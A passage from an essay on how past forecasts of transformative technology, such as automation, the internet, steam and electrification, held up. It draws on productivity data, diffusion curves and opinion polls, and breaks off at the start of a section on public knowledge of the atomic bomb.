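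They began with some arithmetic. If workers produce more per hour and more people want jobs, the economy has to grow fast enough to employ them all. A fall in working hours reduces the growth required:

growth needed to hold unemployment steady ≈ productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours

By the commission's figures for the late 1960s, the growth target was 2.8% + 1.9% − 0.3%, or about 4.4% a year. The economy had grown slightly faster than 4.5% a year since 1960, so the target was demanding but possible. If cybernation had doubled the 2.8% productivity growth, the target would have been about 7.2%, and it would have been reasonable to fear mass unemployment.

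The commission therefore looked for the revolution in the productivity figures. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of that acceleration came from farming, and without agriculture the rate had risen from 2% to 2.5%. The commission found no sharp break in technical progress and did not expect one within ten years. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on slow growth in total spending, and calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

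A large tax cut in early 1964 had tested the two explanations. If machines had made many workers unemployable, extra spending should have produced shortages of skilled labour and done little for everyone else. Instead, unemployment had fallen to 3.8% by the time the commission reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014), and the least educated gained most. Among people with eight years of schooling or less, the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% in 1965, while among college graduates it barely moved. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front and go further back when they need more people.

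The signers could have replied that by 1966 the Vietnam War was adding to demand and so holding unemployment down. Their memorandum said that military and space spending took up 10% of national output, and predicted that unemployment would multiply without it. The commission's evidence could not rule out this explanation, but later evidence mostly does. Defence spending fell from about 9% of output in 1968 to about 3% in 2000, when unemployment was 4%.

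### What failed and what was early

Government figures for the following decades are unkind to the memorandum's main predictions.

| What the signers expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hardly any new jobs in private industry | Total employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 137 million in 2000, mostly through private employers |
| Faster productivity growth | Growth outside farming fell from about 2.8% a year in 1947–73 to about 1.5% in 1973–95 |
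| No substantial fall in Black unemployment | The rate for nonwhite workers fell from 9.8% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, though it stayed about twice the white rate |
| More people giving up on work | The share of men aged 25 to 54 in the labour force fell from about 97% in 1964 to 89% in 2019, while the share of all women rose from 39% to 57% |

The productivity figures are the most damaging evidence against the 1964 warning, because they concern the supposed cause, automation, as well as its effects. If machines had been replacing people as fast as the signers described, each remaining worker would have produced far more. Instead, growth in output per worker slowed and stayed slow for two decades while companies bought millions of computers.

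The signers were early to notice that men were withdrawing from work. They saw that official unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking, and that this group was growing. It kept growing for half a century, although economists blame foreign competition, disability and imprisonment as well as automation. The signers were also partly right about factory employment, which peaked at over 19 million in 1979 and had fallen to under 12 million by 2010, partly because of automation.

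The memorandum's signers wanted radical changes made in the 1960s, and they were wrong about what that decade needed. It would therefore be too generous to call the whole memorandum early, even though similar warnings now accompany AI. The signers called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax" on the Black unemployed, but the Black unemployment rate then fell by a third in five years. A government that believed them might have given up on full employment just as it was becoming achievable.

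The commission made mistakes too. It relied on a projection of 88.7 million workers in 1975, which assumed 3% unemployment. The actual number was about 86 million, which is close because it excludes workers under 16, but unemployment averaged 8.5% that year. The commission also thought productivity growth might accelerate further. Both groups expected too much of technology, but the commission's error was smaller, and it had checked its view against the measure most likely to refute it.

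The commission also recommended a minimum family income, with the government as employer of last resort, because it believed some people would be unable to compete for jobs even in a strong economy. People could therefore support a guaranteed income in 1964 without believing that work was about to disappear.

### *Wired*'s typhoon and Microsoft's wave

The first issue of *Wired*, a magazine about digital culture, went on sale in January 1993 with an editorial by its co-founder Louis Rossetto. He wrote that a digital revolution was "whipping through our lives like a Bengali typhoon" while the mainstream media was "still groping for the snooze button". In the text preserved by Elon University, he described the social changes as "so profound their only parallel is probably the discovery of fire".

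Rossetto's complaint was fair for about three months. In June 1993 the web had only about 130 sites, and few newspapers had explained it to their readers. But *Time* had put the "info highway" on its cover that April, and gave the internet another cover in 1994. *Wired* itself had over 100,000 subscribers within a year, according to Karpf's *On WIRED magazine's startup phase*. The browser company Netscape went public in 1995 at $28 a share, and the stock opened at $70. *Newsweek* called 1995 the year of the internet. Anderson judged in *Imagining the Internet* (2005) that the public had never before debated a new medium so thoroughly.

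Most people had still not used the internet. In 1995, only about 14% of American adults were online, and in a Pew survey 42% had never heard of it. Worldwide there were about 16 million users, fewer than one person in 200. Rossetto was mostly wrong about journalists, but he could have made a decent case about their readers.

On 26 May 1995 Bill Gates sent senior staff at Microsoft a memo, *The Internet Tidal Wave*, that later came out in the government's antitrust case against the company. Gates (1995) gave the internet "the highest level of importance" and called it the most important single development since the IBM personal computer of 1981. He told his executives to use it and listed sites to try. The 1995 Blog's *25 years on* (2020) describes the memo as confirmation that Gates and Microsoft had been slow to see the internet's promise. That is fair, since Netscape was by then well ahead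 of them in browsers.

Gates's claim is much easier to check than Rossetto's comparison with fire, for which there is no similar test. Gates compared the internet with two recent products and said it would set the course of one industry. He explained how he expected this to happen, with more users attracting more content and more content attracting more users. He also predicted that cheap communication would reach most businesses and homes within a decade. By 2005 about two thirds of American adults were online, although only about a third had a fast connection at home.

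### Stoll and the predictions that came true

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had spent two decades online and had once caught a hacker. In February 1995 he published a *Newsweek* article headlined "The Internet? Bah!" It has become a standard example of a bad prediction, and Poynter (2015) calls it "breathtakingly off target". In his worst passage, on shopping, he scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online, and argued that the network had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July.

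The rest of the article has held up better. In the passage reproduced in Wondermark's *True Stuff*, Stoll called it "baloney" that most office work would move onto networks and that digital freedom would make government more democratic. He doubted that a CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and he described the internet as an ocean of unedited data. In 2019, nearly 25 years later, fewer than 6% of American workers mainly worked from home. That changed only with the pandemic, which also gave parents a low opinion of online school. Stoll underestimated what people would buy online, but he was right to doubt that the internet would improve government or replace teachers.

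Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* gives a broader view than one unlucky article. Janna Anderson and 65 students searched nearly 500 publications and collected more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. They did not mark the predictions right or wrong or draw a random sample, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. The database is still useful for comparing kinds of prediction.

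The most accurate predictions were about what the technology would be able to do. In 1992 Peter Huber described combining satellite positioning with a transmitter to track a teenage daughter who had the car keys. Such location tracking is now an ordinary feature of phones. Steve Steinberg warned in 1994 that video conferencing would remove distance as an excuse for missing meetings. In Elon University's *Musings on the Millennium*, one technologist predicted that by 2000 the internet would be the backbone of electronic commerce and would have begun to carry voice and video.

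The same technologist was wrong about prices. He expected usage charges to begin and wrote that "information won't be free anymore", but advertising paid for most of it. Predictions about power also did badly. Elon University's *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995* quotes one writer's claim that a network designed to survive nuclear attack could "withstand corporate America", but a few years later a handful of American corporations came to dominate it.

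People were worst at predicting what the internet would abolish. Anderson lists the things they expected to disappear, including taxes, books, television, copyright law, big corporations, commuting and major cities, all of which still exist. The CD came much closer to disappearing, but it only stored music, and something cheaper did the same job. Cities and taxes serve many purposes, so people still have plenty of reasons to keep them when a technology takes over one. Predicting that something will disappear is also the most extreme claim about the size of a change, because the old thing has to decline to zero.

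Later experts also foresaw the spread of the equipment better than its effects on the people using it. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) revisited surveys from 2005 to 2011 in which experts had described life in 2020. A majority had correctly expected cheap mobile connections across most of the world. But 81% had agreed that the internet would enhance human intelligence, and 72% that it would make governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive. Jamais Cascio, one of the optimists about intelligence, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. Another expert was surprised by how slowly organisations had changed. The experts were volunteers and the researchers chose which eight predictions to revisit, but the pattern matches the older collection.

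### Krugman, the crash and the fax machine

In June 1998, the economist Paul Krugman made the boldest sceptical forecast, writing in the technology magazine *Red Herring* that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He was attacking Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that enthusiasts used to justify enormous expectations. A network of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000. If every pair is worth the same, the network becomes about four times as valuable.

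Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other. This was a valid criticism of the formula, since nearly all of those two million pairs will never exchange a word. But he was wrong to infer that the internet's growth would therefore slow drastically. People turned out to have a lot to say to each other, and they could also join to use a search engine or a bookshop without wanting to talk to other members. Gates's loop of users and content needed only a few popular sites.

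Investors meanwhile made the opposite mistake and overvalued internet companies. The Nasdaq index, which included most of the new ones, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by October 2002. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%. The index did not return to its peak until 2015. Yet between 2000 and 2002 the share of American adults online rose from about half to about six in ten.

The crash was therefore poor evidence that the internet was a fad. Investors were right that people would use it but wrong about how soon it would be profitable, and many bought the wrong companies. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a technology can be enormously useful even when competition passes nearly all of the benefit to customers.

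### Gordon's comparison

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made a more careful case against the internet's importance. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he compared it with electricity, the internal combustion engine, modern chemicals and medicines, indoor plumbing, and earlier communications such as the telephone. Those inventions had cleared streets of horse manure, lit houses at night and ended the daily carrying of water. He argued that much of what people did online was something they already did in another way, such as ordering from a catalogue, and that shops often opened websites only to keep their existing customers.

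Gordon measured the difference with total factor productivity, a rough indicator of technical progress. It rises when output grows by more than extra hours, better-educated workers and more equipment can explain. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that it rose by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57% a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03% a year during the internet's first decade, then fell to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014, while smartphones and fast connections were spreading.

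On these figures the internet looks like a moderate success followed by a disappointment. In 2005, the year Krugman had named in his forecast, output per hour had been growing at close to 3% a year for a decade, about twice the earlier rate, and he looked plainly wrong. By 2015 the boom had faded and his forecast seemed only exaggerated. The internet doesn't account for the whole boom, because much of it came from the production of computers and the reorganisation of big retailers.

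Part of the disappointment may be due to delay, since electricity also took decades to raise productivity. A simpler explanation is that a conspicuous technology can affect only a small part of the economy. The total gain is roughly that part's share of the economy multiplied by the saving there. If an invention cuts costs by 30% in industries that make up 5% of the economy, the total gain is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.15% a year, which would be hard to find in the statistics even though people in those industries would remember it as an upheaval.

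### What productivity leaves out

Economic statistics value goods and services mostly at the price people pay for them. A family that once spent $1,000 on an encyclopaedia and now looks things up for free has reduced measured spending by $1,000, although it probably has more information than before. An evening spent messaging friends adds almost nothing to measured output.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure this missing value in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They asked Americans whether they would keep a service or give it up for a given sum, and varied the sum. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, about $8,400 to go without email, and only about $320 to go without social media.

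These sums suggest that the internet matters far more than its share of national output implies, but they should not be added together, because losing search would hurt more if people also lost email. Most of the choices were also hypothetical. And people may want a lot of money to give up email because employers and banks now assume that everyone has it, so their answers may reflect dependence as much as benefit. The same survey on running water would presumably produce figures larger than most people's incomes, which Gordon could fairly cite.

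People can also put a high price on something that does them little good. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Typical users wanted about $100 to do it, so by that measure a month of Facebook was worth that much to them. Yet those who deactivated their accounts gained about an hour a day and reported slightly higher well-being.

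The slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004 was mostly real, although free internet services may have improved people's lives by more than the statistics show. Chad Syverson, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), calculated that the slowdown had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year in output by 2015. Existing estimates of the internet's uncounted value fell far short of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of other countries, and it was no worse in those that used digital technology most.

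### Choosing a measure in advance

Someone who has predicted an enormous change can nearly always find one measure on which it happened, and a critic can find another on which it didn't. The way to prevent this is to choose the measure before the results are in, based on what the speaker wants people to do. The 1964 warning proposed replacing wages with guaranteed incomes, so employment was the right test of its claim. Pointing out later that computers had transformed offices would not have been a defence.

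Rossetto wanted journalists to report on social change, so how people meet their partners is a better test of his claim than productivity. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2019 that about 39% of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 had met online, which was hardly possible when *Wired* first appeared. This change deserved more coverage than it got in January 1993, whether or not the comparison with fire holds.

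Gordon's figures would have been the most useful ones for a finance ministry planning its tax revenue in 1995, but a newspaper publisher had more use for a forecast of where advertisers would go. In 1993 the novelist Michael Crichton predicted in *Wired* that the mass media would be gone within ten years, but American newspapers were still very profitable in 2003. Their advertising revenue then fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2020. That loss is too small to notice in national output, but it helped to close some 2,000 newspapers.

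## Is it coming as soon as claimed? The Industrial Revolution and electrification

The Industrial Revolution is probably the best example of people living through an enormous change without realising it. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading British economists of the period, wrote as though nothing like it could happen. But the change was so slow that for decades at a time there was little for them to see.

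### What the economists missed

The American economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1976, the bicentenary of *The Wealth of Nations*, that Adam Smith had not noticed the Industrial Revolution. Smith's famous example of efficient manufacture is a pin workshop, where the gain comes mainly from dividing the job among several people. He said very little about cotton. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, agrees and thinks Smith's contemporaries missed it too. James Watt, who later transformed the steam engine, worked in an instrument workshop at Glasgow University while Smith taught there. Thorstein Veblen had made a similar point in *The Vested Interests and the Common Man* (1919), writing that the new industry began under Smith's eyes but that Smith described industry in the terms of an older order.

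Adam Smith did notice technical progress. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016) cites his claim that the price of watches may have fallen by 95% in a century. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda checked this against the values that courts recorded for more than 3,200 stolen watches. They found that prices fell by about 75% per century before adjusting for better quality, so if anything, Smith exaggerated the fall.

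The dates also support his case. *The Wealth of Nations* came out in March 1776, the same month Watt's first commercial engines started work. Richard Arkwright's first water-powered cotton mill was five years old. Readers today know which of these businesses mattered, but in 1776 they were a few promising ventures in a mostly agricultural country.

Malthus and Ricardo wrote decades later and do not have that excuse. Wrigley argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that all three economists were unaware of the transformation and dismissed its possibility. They had a good argument. Production needs labour, capital and land, and the supply of land is fixed. More people need more food, more cloth needs more sheep pasture, and more iron needs more woodland for charcoal. As an economy expands, farmers have to use poorer land or work the good land harder, so each extra worker and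 each extra pound of capital produces less. On this argument, better techniques could delay the end of growth but not prevent it.

This accurately described every economy up to that time. It failed because coal let people get heat, and later motion, without using the surface of the land. By 1850, England burned so much coal that replacing it with firewood would have required a forest larger than England.

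The classical economists knew about machines and expected some growth, but they did not see that it could continue for centuries. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* in 1821, in which he conceded that machines could harm workers. Smith thought that perhaps no country had yet become as rich as its land and situation allowed, so he probably did not expect growth to end soon. Wrigley thinks the important question about the Industrial Revolution is why the growth did not stop, and nobody in 1800 had evidence that it would continue.

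### Who did notice

People whose jobs were at risk noticed the Industrial Revolution very early. Lancashire spinners broke James Hargreaves's spinning jennies in 1768. In 1799 the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto wrote of an industrial revolution in France, one of the first known uses of the phrase. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate and statistician, wrote in 1814 that nobody could contemplate the last thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment".

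In 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle called the period "the Age of Machinery" in an article for the *Edinburgh Review*. He described weavers losing their work to faster machines, and growing concentrations of wealth that widened the gap between rich and poor. He treated the change as obvious, writing that the gain in human power was a reflection that "forces itself on every one", and he opened the article by complaining about the amount of prophecy at the time. He worried that people had begun to think mechanically and to trust institutions and procedures over individual effort.

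Engels, who said in 1845 that people were only beginning to recognise the importance of the change, was therefore late by the standards of well-informed people. He was 24 and had just spent almost two years at his father's firm in Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade. His figures show why the change was obvious there. Britain imported less than 5 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1770s and 528 million in 1841. Imports grew by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years.

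### What a person could see in ten years

The rest of the economy moved much more slowly. Nicholas Crafts, in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), estimated how fast national output per person grew:

| Period | Growth per person per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% | 3.6% |
| 1801–31 | 0.52% | 5.3% |

These figures are uncertain. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated growth in 1780–1801 at 1.08% a year, or about 11% over ten years. But even 11% would have been hard to notice, because incomes rose and fell with the harvest. The average price of wheat rose from about 52 shillings a quarter in 1798 to almost 120 shillings in 1801, so a family that had become 4% better off since 1790 could not have noticed the gain.

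On VoxEU, Wrigley describes the fundamental feature of the Industrial Revolution as growth fast enough to double output in fifty years or less, which requires at least about 15% a decade. The population of England and Wales was growing about that fast in the early nineteenth century, so an economy that only just met his standard would not have made people richer on average. Wage data support this. Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

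Someone who claimed in 1780 that machines would make ordinary people much richer, and that nobody was paying attention, would have been right about the change, its size and the neglect. But if they had predicted that it would happen within twenty years, they would have been too early by more than half a century.

Steam power had an even longer *diffusion lag*, the time between a technology's first working use and its effect on most of the economy or society. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, but coal mining, cotton and metal manufacture still accounted for two thirds of Britain's steam power in 1870. Ristuccia and Solomou conclude in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* that steam took more than 150 years to come into general use.

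### Electric light had an audience from the start

Electricity was much harder to miss. When Thomas Edison told reporters in the autumn of 1878 that he had solved the problem of electric lighting, gas company shares fell in London, although he did not yet have a working lamp. About 3,000 people went to his New Jersey laboratory on New Year's Eve 1879 to see one. The Chicago world's fair of 1893, which used electric light on a scale few visitors had seen, had about 27 million admissions in a country of about 67 million people.

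Some experts dismissed electric light too, and they were better informed than the crowds. William Preece, an electrical engineer at the British Post Office, said in February 1879 that dividing electric light among many small lamps was "an absolute ignis fatuus", or illusion. He had calculated that each lamp added to a circuit would severely dim the others, which was true of the circuits he considered. Edison avoided the problem by designing lamps with a high electrical resistance, which needed only a small current. Because the power lost in a wire depends on the square of the current, delivering the same power at twice the voltage and half the current cuts the loss to a quarter and allows thinner, cheaper copper wire. That December Henry Morton, president of the Stevens Institute of Technology, called Edison's lamp "a conspicuous failure", but within three years Edison was selling light to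 customers in lower Manhattan.

Later complaints of neglect were about how people would use electricity. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that manufacturers saw it only as a way to bring power to the factory, when they should also be using it to distribute power inside. He was right, but most manufacturers took decades to do this.

In the *Report of the Giant Power Survey Board* (1925), Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, and the engineer Morris Cooke wanted to build large power stations beside coal mines, link them into one network and extend it to farms. They thought the public had hardly begun to grasp what this would do. Steam had concentrated industry in cities, and Pinchot expected electricity to disperse it again and revive country life. He considered a national electricity monopoly inevitable and wrote that the question was "whether we shall regulate it or whether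 it shall regulate us".

Over half of American homes had electricity in 1925, so it is hard to say that Americans were ignoring it. But fewer than one farm in twenty had it, and Pinchot and Cooke had a strong case that power companies were neglecting farmers. Their forecast for the countryside was wrong. Farms eventually got electricity, but the share of Americans living on farms still fell from about 30% in 1920 to under 9% in 1960.

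### Forty years from the power station to the productive factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, suggested an explanation in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) by comparing computers with electricity. Electricity had disappointed people in the same way in 1900, about twenty years after the first power stations, and the gains came in the 1920s. The delay was due to how factories used power, which Devine (1983) had reconstructed in *From Shafts to Wires* from engineers' accounts of the time.

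In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows underneath. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire factory. Friction and belts wasted between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

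Factory owners first used electricity in the 1880s by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and leaving everything else, including the layout, unchanged. A textile mill might run over a thousand looms from a single motor. The switch made the work cleaner and the speed steadier.

From the 1890s, some factories changed to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Managers could now shut down a department that had no work and put related machines together in separate workshops. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%, which was too little for a manufacturer to scrap a working steam engine.

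The big gains came with *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor. It looked extravagant, because the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. A group's machines rarely all need full power at once, but a machine's own motor has to be powerful enough for its heaviest job. In return for the extra capacity, manufacturers could put machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. With no belts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting. They no longer needed heavy roofs to carry the shafts, and they could move or add a machine without stopping the others.

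Manufacturers who used electric drive often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

These benefits depended on other changes, which were slow. Machine tools needed built-in motors, but a 1928 textbook still described only a trend in that direction. Most factories needed cheap power from utilities, which did not overtake factories' own generators until the 1910s. Above all, companies had buildings and steam engines that still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to this, because replacing them did not pay. Many owners who kept their shafts until 1920 had probably understood electricity well and calculated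 that switching earlier would lose money.

The gain was large when it came. According to David and Wright, American manufacturers' output relative to their labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. In his 1990 paper, David attributed about half of the acceleration, in a statistical sense, to the growth of electric motors driving machinery inside factories.

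### Was it electricity?

Many other things changed in American factories in the 1920s. David and Wright themselves give a second cause, the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged over a million people a year in the decade before 1914. Industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices, so employers had good reason to hire more carefully and use workers better. Devine's longer report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also describes improvements in management. Over five years, Henry Ford's company cut the time from iron ore in the mine to a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), would give more credit to America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones than to electricity or the car.

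The timing is also disputed. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) separated the long-run trend in American output per worker from the business cycle, and found that the trend accelerated between 1906 and 1924 and then levelled off at a higher rate. If so, the delay was shorter than David thought, and part of the gain came before unit drive was common.

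The same two economists later compared five countries and found no general productivity gain from electricity. Productivity in Britain and Japan improved gradually between the wars. French productivity rose quickly in the 1920s and then stagnated, and German productivity grew no faster than in earlier good periods. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22.

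These findings seriously weaken the claim that David's account is a law that applies to every major technology, but they weaken his explanation of the American delay less. Germany had lost a war and been through hyperinflation, which could have cancelled out a gain from electricity. If factories take decades to reorganise around electric motors, five years of British data are too few to reveal much.

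David later warned against using electrification to predict the pace of computerisation, and the same caution applies to people who now use it to argue that AI will spread slowly. His history shows that a technology can have an enormous effect even after a long delay, but not how long AI will take.

### The arithmetic of a slow start

The spread of a new technology often follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Adoption is slow while few people have the technology, fastest when half of them do, and slow again as the last holdouts convert. If s is the share that has adopted at time t, and t₀ is the date at which the share reaches 50%, then:

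s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The rate r sets the speed. Rearranging gives ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = r(t − t₀), so any two points are enough to find it. Suppose that electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery went from 5% to 50% in 20 years. At 50% the left side is 0 and at 5% it is −2.944, so:

r = 2.944 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.147 a year

To go from 10% to 90%, the left side has to rise from −2.197 to 2.197:

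4.394 ÷ 0.147 ≈ 30 years

David's dates fit this example, since he put the share at about 5% in 1899 and half around 1920. The other years are a better test because they were not used to choose the curve. The last column comes from Devine's data on American manufacturing.

| Year | Share on the curve | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1.2% | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | 5% | just under 5% |
| 1909 | 19% | just under 25% |
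| 1919 | 50% | just over 53% |
| 1929 | 81% | about 78% |

The curve fits well from 1899 on and helps explain why the gains arrived late. At r = 0.147, the share rises by only 0.7 percentage points a year when it is at 5%, but by 3.7 points when it is at 50%. Even if every converted factory had benefited immediately, the effect on national productivity would have been about five times as large in 1919 as in 1899.

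A logistic curve would have been a poor guide to electrification in 1899. A forecaster who fitted one to electricity's share of factory power in 1889 and 1899 would have found a growth rate of about 0.30 a year, twice the later rate, and would have predicted that electricity would supply half of factory power by 1909. It supplied a quarter that year and did not reach half until 1919. The forecaster would have had accurate data, the right type of curve and the right technology, and would also have had to assume that electricity would eventually take over completely, which nobody knew in 1899.

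### What it costs to be early

An investor who is right about everything except the date can still lose most of their money. Suppose £100 invested in a new technology will eventually return £400, and the investor could earn 8% a year elsewhere. The £400 is worth £185 today if it arrives in 10 years, which makes the investment excellent, but only £40 if it arrives in 30. The break-even point is 18 years. People who bought internet shares in early 2000 lost money this way, as did the British investors who rushed into electric lighting companies in 1882, most of which soon failed.

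Sebastian de Ferranti, an engineer in his twenties, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In the late 1880s he designed a huge power station at Deptford, on the Thames, to supply central London at 10,000 volts, while other companies were building small stations near their customers. He was right that electricity would come from large, distant stations, but the equipment was unreliable, a fire cut off the supply, and many customers left. The company parted with him in 1891, and its shareholders waited more than a decade for a dividend.

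A factory owner could lose money in the same way by acting too soon. One who scrapped a good steam engine in 1895 paid for expensive electricity and for machine tools that were not designed for motors. A neighbour who waited until the engine wore out in 1915 could buy cheaper power and better machines, and copy a layout that worked. The neighbour gave up some output in the meantime, but waiting was usually the better choice for an existing factory. Someone building a new one had much less reason to wait.

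Acting early risks much less money when the preparation is inexpensive and stays useful. Pinchot and Cooke failed to get their plan through the Pennsylvania legislature, but the survey had cost very little compared with a power network. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt put Cooke in charge of the new Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to build power lines to farms. About one American farm in nine had electricity then, and twenty years later more than nine in ten did.

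## Are people ignoring it? Public attention to the atomic bomb and Covid-19

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and only 2% mentioned controlling the atomic bomb. By the following summer, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb and very few doubted its power. People can know about a danger without ranking it first, so someone could accurately cite the first figure to argue that the public was ignoring the bomb, or the second to argue that it wasn't.

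### Ways to measure attention

Since 1939, Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The question is *open-ended*, so people name an issue themselves instead of rating issues from a list. The answers show an issue's *salience*, meaning how prominent it is in people's minds when they judge what matters. Salience differs from opinion, since someone can have a firm opinion about nuclear weapons and still not think of them when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem.

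Jackson (1946) gives the full results for October 1945 in *The Quarter's Polls*. Jobs came first with 42% and strikes second with 32%, while world peace got 7%. The percentages add up to 121%, so people gave about 1.2 answers each. When people give so few answers, one issue can hardly gain unless another loses. If everyone had ranked the bomb second but named only their top problem, it would have scored zero. Gallup's wording, "during the next year", also favoured jobs and strikes over a weapon that no other country yet had.

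*Americans' Coronavirus Concerns* (2020) reports a Pew Research Center poll from mid-March that year in which 70% of Americans called the coronavirus a major threat to the economy and 47% called it a major threat to the population's health. In Gallup's open-ended question that month, only 13% named it as the top problem. Part of the gap is due to timing, because Gallup began its interviews about a week before Pew and the news was getting worse every day. But most of it probably comes from the questions, since Pew's respondents could call the virus a major threat without having to choose between it and other issues.

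Counts of news stories help compare decades, but they measure what editors published, not what people read. In 1946, 85% of Americans had a working radio, but fewer than four in ten said they listened to programmes about world affairs. Researchers can also count hearings and laws. A legislature has limited time, so its timetable shows which issues politicians were willing to postpone. Baumgartner and Jones built data sets that trace the US government's attention to different issues over about 50 years.

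Spending is usually the best evidence that a government takes something seriously, but it often comes late and can be secret. The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb before the public knew the project existed. Chatham House therefore distinguishes an issue's public salience from its political salience, which is its importance to policymakers.

### Why attention moves on

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem tends to go through five stages. At first only specialists care about the problem, though it may already be serious. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that they can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage they discover how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, some become discouraged, others get bored, and interest gradually declines as a newer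 problem takes over. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes set up in the second stage are often still at work.

Downs relied on his impression of one issue, pollution. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on the American federal government by coding 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak. The 1970s accounted for 67% of the changes in environmental organisations and 54% of those in energy. These peaks came when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

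In five policy areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure is probably too high, because the data for the 1930s cover less than seven years, and housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, shows no such rise. But Peters and Hogwood give a good reason to be careful with polls, since an issue that few people name may be one that nobody has noticed yet or one that the public has handed over to a permanent staff.

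The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, explained the same ups and downs by a shortage of space. A newspaper has a limited number of pages, a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and even sympathetic people run out of time and money. Hilgartner and Bosk called these limits "carrying capacities". Problems compete for the space, and those that keep producing drama usually win. Success in one place also helps in another, since hearings produce news stories, which prompt more hearings. In the hierarchy that Geels and Penna (2015) draw from this work, a few problems have "celebrity status", professionals and campaigners keep a larger number alive, and most remain on the margins.

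If this is right, the number of prominent problems depends on how much space there is for them, not on how many serious problems exist. Most people are therefore ignoring almost any given problem, and a complaint that they are ignoring it will nearly always be correct in a weak sense. Anyone who says a problem gets too little attention has to say which other issue should get less. In October 1945 that would have meant telling people to worry less about jobs, when millions of soldiers were coming home and everyone over 25 remembered the Depression. The public was wrong about jobs, since unemployment averaged about 4% in 1946. But the strikes they also feared grew into the largest wave in American history.

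### What people knew about the bomb

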